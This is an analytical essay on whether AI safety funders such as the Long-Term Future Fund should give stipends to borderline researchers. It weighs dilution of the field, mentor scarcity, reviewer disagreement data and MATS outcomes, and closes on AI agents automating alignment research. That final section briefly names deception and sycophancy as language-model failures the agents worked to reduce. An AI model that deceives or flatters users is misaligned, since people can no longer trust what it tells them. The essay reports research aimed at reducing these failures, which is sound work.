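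Another manager agreed, but only because the fund was so short of money at the time. If the bar returned to its lower level of early 2023, the fund would again pay promising people to learn the field, and this manager expected those grants to be more likely to advance AI capabilities than grants to people who could already get a job at Anthropic and chose not to. A grant keeps someone out of an AI company only if one would have hired them. Many borderline applicants would not have been hired, and some recipients who use a stipend to build a track record will then apply to the companies anyway. Independence from AI companies is therefore a better argument for paying strong researchers well than for paying more weak ones.

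Funders have networks of their own. In an August 2023 comment on Bergal's reflections, Rebecca Kagan wrote that the LTFF relied on people its managers knew, and that this mostly helped effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong). She had left the fund for lack of time, and she didn't return because she had become sceptical of money moving mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. One of the grants Zhu recommended in 2019 went to Srinivasan, and Zhu disclosed that the two had founded a software company together.

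She was criticising the LTFF itself, which was supposed to be open to unproven researchers, and she did not mention people leaving for AI companies. She proposed hiring managers with more time and giving them more support. A fund that lowers its bar without doing this may just give grants to more of the people its managers already know. Better outreach might also help, since one manager said in the question session that few relevant applications came from developing countries, where a stipend buys more.

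### Mentors and organisations

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the LTFF should fund most people who could get into a machine learning PhD at any university, if they were motivated, worked full-time and had good mentors. On the same conditions, he included about as many others, such as strong programmers who lack the skills that academia rewards. He had been asked how many people could do useful alignment work, and answered with whom to fund because that was a stricter test. He argued that mentors already had useful ideas that more people could help develop. He called this "normal science", the historian Thomas Kuhn's term for work within an accepted framework.

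But there were too few mentors. Shah said they spent their time on the strongest people, so the weakest had no mentor and were not worth funding. He hoped researchers would eventually write down their frameworks clearly enough for newcomers to work alone.

Shah and Soares disagreed about how much of the work ordinary researchers can do. Soares thought most people can't make progress without a rare guiding intuition, whereas Shah thought they could rely on a mentor's. Neither view offers much support for funding a borderline researcher who has no strong idea and nobody to supply one. A funder might learn more about such applicants by asking who will meet with them every week than by asking how talented they are.

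Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently co-founded Apollo Research, argued in 2023 that the field was wasting talent but that stipends were the wrong way to use it. He called independent research a temporary solution for a small group of people. He wrote that people with families or established careers rarely take the risk, that women were more reluctant than men in his experience, and that most people work better in a team. His rough impression was that there were twice as many able people as places if they had to contribute within a month, and 20 times as many if they had six months and decent mentoring.

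Hobbhahn wanted funders to offer new groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, including computing power and an office. A group of five would cost $500,000 to $1.5 million, as much as 12 to 36 average LTFF grants. He admitted that he was biased, having just started an organisation. He answered the objection that mentors were scarce by saying that fairly junior researchers could already mentor others, and would improve by doing it. If he is right, new organisations would ease the mentor shortage that made Shah's weakest candidates not worth funding. But they could also teach bad habits to more people at once if junior mentors are poor judges of research.

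### When failures cost more than money

In Karnofsky's example, the grant that fails achieves nothing but does no harm. Hobbhahn made a similar assumption when he wrote that little is lost when an organisation fails, because most of its staff would otherwise have contributed nothing. People who worry about dilution expect failures to do more harm.

Suppose a fund makes 50 grants of $42,000, the LTFF's average, and one of them produces research worth $5 million. The fund has spent $2.1 million, for a net gain of $2.9 million. To cancel that gain, the other 49 grants would each have to do about $59,000 of damage to the field, which is more than each grant cost. If the one success is worth $2.5 million, about $8,000 of damage per failure would cancel the gain. If Wentworth is right about the median researcher, the damage per failure rises as weak work takes up more of the field, so a policy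 that is worthwhile for 50 grants might not be for 500.

Nobody has measured this damage. Karnofsky told funders to consider the worst plausible outcome of a grant as well as the best, and to investigate more carefully when the worst was bad. That is difficult for a fund that pays individuals. Zhang conceded in a 2023 appeal that the LTFF had much less control over its grantees than the head of a medium-sized organisation has over staff, and so was less able to stop someone from publishing dangerous information or harming the field's reputation. Evaluators may also disagree about which grants are risky. Caleb Parikh wrote in reply to Bergal's post that quite a few grants that looked marginal to some managers looked "pretty negative" to others, particularly the more experienced ones.

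Oliver Habryka had faced the problem in 2019, when he recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a PhD student working on ways to limit an AI system's side effects. Habryka admired Turner for teaching himself the mathematics in public, asking for criticism early and soon making original contributions, but thought the research direction was very unlikely to solve the core problems. He wrote that without support from other researchers whose judgement he trusted, he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not one so large, because he feared diverting attention from better approaches and "a potential dilution of the field". He asked around and found people who were excited about the work. This took time, and the fund's managers had more of it in that round, when they made 23 grants, than they did by 2023.

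## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

When Habryka asked around about Turner, he was weighing what the grant might achieve against what it might cost the rest of the field. A simple formula shows how much depends on that cost. Suppose a grant either succeeds or achieves nothing. It is worth making if

*p* × *V* > *c* + *d*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of a success after subtracting the salary the researcher will need in later years, *c* is the grant, and *d* is its cost to everyone else, including the time of the people who read the work.

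As an illustration, if a grant is $50,000 and a success is worth $1 million, the funder breaks even at a 5 percent chance of success, provided nobody else bears any cost. If the grant also costs others $25,000, the break-even chance rises to 7.5 percent.

The harm to others may also grow as weak grants accumulate, as Wentworth's median researcher problem implies. Suppose each applicant has an 8 percent chance of success, and the *n*th grant does $250 × *n* of harm to everyone else. Before subtracting that harm, each grant gains $30,000 on average, so the funder should stop at the 120th grant. If a success is worth $2 million, the funder should stop at the 440th. Someone who wants to fund many people and someone who fears dilution could both accept this formula but use different numbers.

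### Can evaluators tell good applicants from weak ones?

If nobody can predict who will succeed, funding everyone makes sense only if the average applicant is good enough. Suppose that five of 100 applicants would succeed. If scores don't predict success, each applicant has a 5 percent chance, at which a grant just breaks even when *d* is zero and loses money when *d* is higher. But if half of the future successes are in the top-scoring fifth, applicants in that fifth have a 12.5 percent chance and the others have about 3 percent. The funder should then fund only the top fifth.

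Medical research has some of the most careful measurements of how well evaluators agree. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) imitated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. It compared the ratings and written critiques that 43 reviewers gave to the same group of 25 applications, and found no agreement about quality. The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on who reviewed the application than on the research it proposed.

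However, the NIH had eventually funded all of these proposals, some at once and others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. So the reviewers had to tell excellent proposals from good ones, which is harder than spotting hopeless ones. But agreement was also low in an experiment where 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which had not been funded.

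Discussing grant applications can make reviewers on the same panel agree more without making different panels agree more. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reported agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After panel discussion, agreement was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them.

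AI safety researchers had similar trouble. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten of them, with between six months and four years of experience in the field, to score 135 research proposals from 1 to 5. An AI model had written three proposals for each of 45 questions, and four researchers scored each set of three. When one researcher preferred a proposal to another, a second researcher agreed 53 percent of the time, which is about chance. After the researchers discussed their scores in pairs, the two pairs agreed 49 percent of the time. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68 percent, only for judgements that researchers still felt strongly confident about after discussion.

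Baig and colleagues then selected 92 comparisons in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimated that other researchers would agree with 77 percent of these judgements. In the 50 comparisons where another researcher had scored both proposals, they found 83 percent agreement. So experienced researchers can often agree when the difference is large. Two applications near a funding bar have nearly the same score, so a funder choosing between them is closer to the 53 percent case.

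More time would remove only some of the disagreement. Misreading the proposal caused 17 percent of the disagreements, but 23 percent came from different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalise. Another 21 percent arose because the researchers weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that each researcher had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. The researchers also knew nothing about who would do the work, whereas the decision to fund an unproven researcher rests mostly on a judgement about the person.

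MATS, the mentoring programme, has better data on people. *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three successive cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows, the applications accounted for 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings. A coding test helped predict who got in, but MATS (2026) found that it did not predict mentors' ratings. MATS's analysts concluded that reviewers could at best hope to identify the people least likely to succeed, and that ranking people within the top fifth was largely guesswork. MATS had already turned away most applicants, so its fellows differed less from one another than the LTFF's applicants did. Applications would probably predict more in a less selected group.

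Lawrence Chan, the former LTFF evaluator, argues in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* that interviews, first impressions and work trials all misjudge newcomers. OpenAI twice rejected him for an internship without an interview. He also collected one senior researcher's retrospective ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. On a ten-point scale, the ratings barely changed on average, with a standard deviation of 1.37 points, so most people ended near where they started. But the two who did best had initially seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". If that pattern is common, evaluators will be roughly right about most people but wrong about the few who matter most for hits-based giving. However, this evidence comes from one person's memory, and two people are a very small sample.

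Experienced LTFF managers believed they could see things that others missed. Parikh noted that they saw harm in some grants their colleagues thought marginal. Bergal wrote that evaluators she considered weaker sometimes wanted to reject a grant she thought really good, or missed a reason to think one was bad. She often couldn't tell from their summaries whether this had happened, so she felt she had to read the whole application herself. Neither she nor Parikh compared these judgements with what the grantees later achieved. The experienced managers may have judged better, or they may have come to share the same opinions, as members of an NIH panel do.

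This suggests that a fund can screen out clearly poor applications but should not rely much on small differences among the rest. The researchers in Biocompare's report recommended a modified lottery, in which reviewers remove the flawed proposals and chance helps decide among the others. For the LTFF, this would have saved time on exactly the applications that were slowest to decide. But a lottery does not show whether its entrants are worth funding on average.

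### Do small grants produce strong researchers?

Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) is the main outside attempt to find out what became of LTFF grantees. It covers grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, whose recipients had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere briefly searched for each one on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and judged each grant's outcome mainly against its stated purpose.

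| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants did at least as well as expected, or 11 of the 17 he could judge. He left out another five, worth $195,000, because of conflicts of interest. The missing information matters because the six grants he could find little about made up more than a third of the money. When he followed up on some of the grantees, he learned they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

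These results are better than one would expect if nearly all small grants failed. But a grant for a modest project could count as a success without changing much, and the table cannot show whether one grant was worth more than all the others combined. One of the two examples Sempere published was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. The grant clearly succeeded, but it is weak evidence about research stipends.

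Sempere also noticed that people who had already done similar work did significantly better. He suggested that people might first pursue an idea unpaid, show that they can do it, and get funding later. This would spare funders many failures but exclude people who can't afford to work unpaid. In a discussion of the review, he added that individuals with research projects had mostly done well, and that those who hadn't seemed to have vaguer plans, though he might have been judging the plans by their results. Only one of the grants was for upskilling, so his review offers almost no evidence about students who want a stipend to learn the field.

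It also doesn't show what the grantees would have done without the money. Someone could study this with the LTFF's records by taking applicants who scored between 2.0 and 2.5 and comparing the later careers of those who applied shortly before the bar rose in November 2022 with those who applied shortly after. The comparison would be imperfect, because the collapse of FTX also made it harder to find other grants and jobs, but it would cover exactly the marginal applicants in dispute. The fund has not published such a comparison.

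*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that MATS had supported 446 fellows in four years, that about 80 percent of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10 percent had co-founded AI safety organisations, including Apollo Research. MATS published these figures to attract applicants, but its publication records also show that many fellows go on to do research. In MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 57 of the 75 people tracked from the sixth cohort published at least once in the roughly two years after the programme.

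Those people had passed a highly selective process. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied and about 120 received offers. Many of those selected might have entered the field anyway, and MATS has not published what happened to the applicants it narrowly rejected. In an earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 10 percent of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months. These figures are the alumni's own guesses about what would have happened without the programme. MATS describes the results of its more recent survey, from the third quarter of 2025, as an upper bound on its effect, because the 123 respondents were probably more successful and more engaged than the alumni who did not reply.

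MATS also gives its fellows more than money. The summer 2026 programme offered a mentor, a research manager, housing and $12,000 of computing power on top of a $15,000 stipend for 12 weeks. When MATS asked alumni how it had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Someone working alone on a stipend would have to find most of these elsewhere. The MATS figures support Shah's condition that a researcher should have a good mentor, but they can't show that the same people would have done well with only a stipend, let alone that weaker applicants would.

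### Does a larger field make slower progress?

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that when a field publishes more papers each year, a larger share of citations goes to papers that are already highly cited, the list of most-cited papers changes less, and new papers are less likely to disrupt existing work. They suggest that readers with too much to read fall back on work they already know, and that when many new ideas appear at once, they can keep one another from becoming widely known.

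This supports a somewhat different worry about dilution from Wentworth's. He feared that newcomers would replace good standards with bad ones, whereas Chu and Evans found that large numbers of papers entrench established ideas. If the established work in alignment is good, entrenchment would protect it. But it would hurt people with unusual new approaches, the same people funders should support according to the argument from exploration. The effect doesn't depend on the extra papers being poor, since there could be too many good papers to read.

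Much of this may not apply to alignment. The largest fields in the study publish tens of thousands of papers a year, while MATS fellows co-authored just over 150 in four years. In a field as small as alignment, a researcher can still ask a colleague what is worth reading. The study is also observational, and big fields differ from small ones in other ways, such as age and how universities reward publication. But alignment has few experienced readers. If the number of newcomers grows much faster than the number of people able to judge their work, those readers could be overwhelmed long before the field approaches the size of electrical engineering. The number of papers per competent reader, which the study did not measure, probably matters more than the total.

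Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, thinks the field could deal with any such problem as it arose. In *AI safety undervalues founders* he proposes strict standards for research grants and advanced programmes, better moderation of crowded forums and, as a last resort, fewer grants. He adds that growth need not lower average quality, because most smart people don't yet work on AI safety, and he expects a larger field would do more good even if average quality fell. The evidence partly supports him, because evaluators can probably keep out the weakest work. But strict standards take up good evaluators' time, which is one of the harms included in *d*. And a funder who later stops making grants can't remove the researchers and habits that earlier grants brought in.

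MATS is a test case, and people who know it well disagree about the result. Habryka argued in public that the median participant had got worse over several cohorts, and that many could no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd replied that technical ability had risen and that the programme now had more mentors doing experiments and fewer doing theory. MATS's own analysis found no rise or fall in mentors' ratings of participants, which averaged between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each of four cohorts. But mentors rate the skills they want, so if a programme recruits mentors who care mostly about machine learning, ratings could stay level while participants understand less and less about the wider problem. Habryka would call that a decline, while Kidd regards much of it as an improvement. More data on the same ratings would not settle the argument, because they disagree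 about what alignment researchers should be good at.

### How AI agents change the value of another researcher

Most of this evidence dates from when people had to do the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave part of the job to AI agents. The agents proposed training methods and data to reduce ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced each failure while largely preserving the model's general abilities. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods did better than ideas from experienced researchers, and agents that started from human ideas did no better than those that started without them.

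A borderline applicant who wants six months to try a known technique on a known benchmark now competes with such agents. If agents halve the value of a successful human researcher, from $1 million to $500,000, the break-even chance in the earlier example rises from 5 to 10 percent, or to 15 percent with a $25,000 cost to others. But agents could also make a successful researcher more valuable, because someone who knows which questions to ask can use them to do the work of a team. If the value of a success rises to $2 million, the break-even chance falls to 2.5 percent, or 3.75 percent with the same cost to others. Agents therefore strengthen the case for funding someone with unusual judgement and weaken it for paying someone to learn to run standard experiments.

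Funders find judgement hard to recognise, and AI doesn't yet do it for them. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices in 60 percent of the 92 comparisons, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. AI also makes applicants harder to assess. In MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 393 applicants took a test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS flagged 24 for misusing AI tools, and they scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the 64.4 for honest applicants in the top category.

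The agents' success was also limited to failures that researchers already know how to measure. Human researchers may therefore remain useful longest in theoretical work, where the worry about dilution is also strongest.
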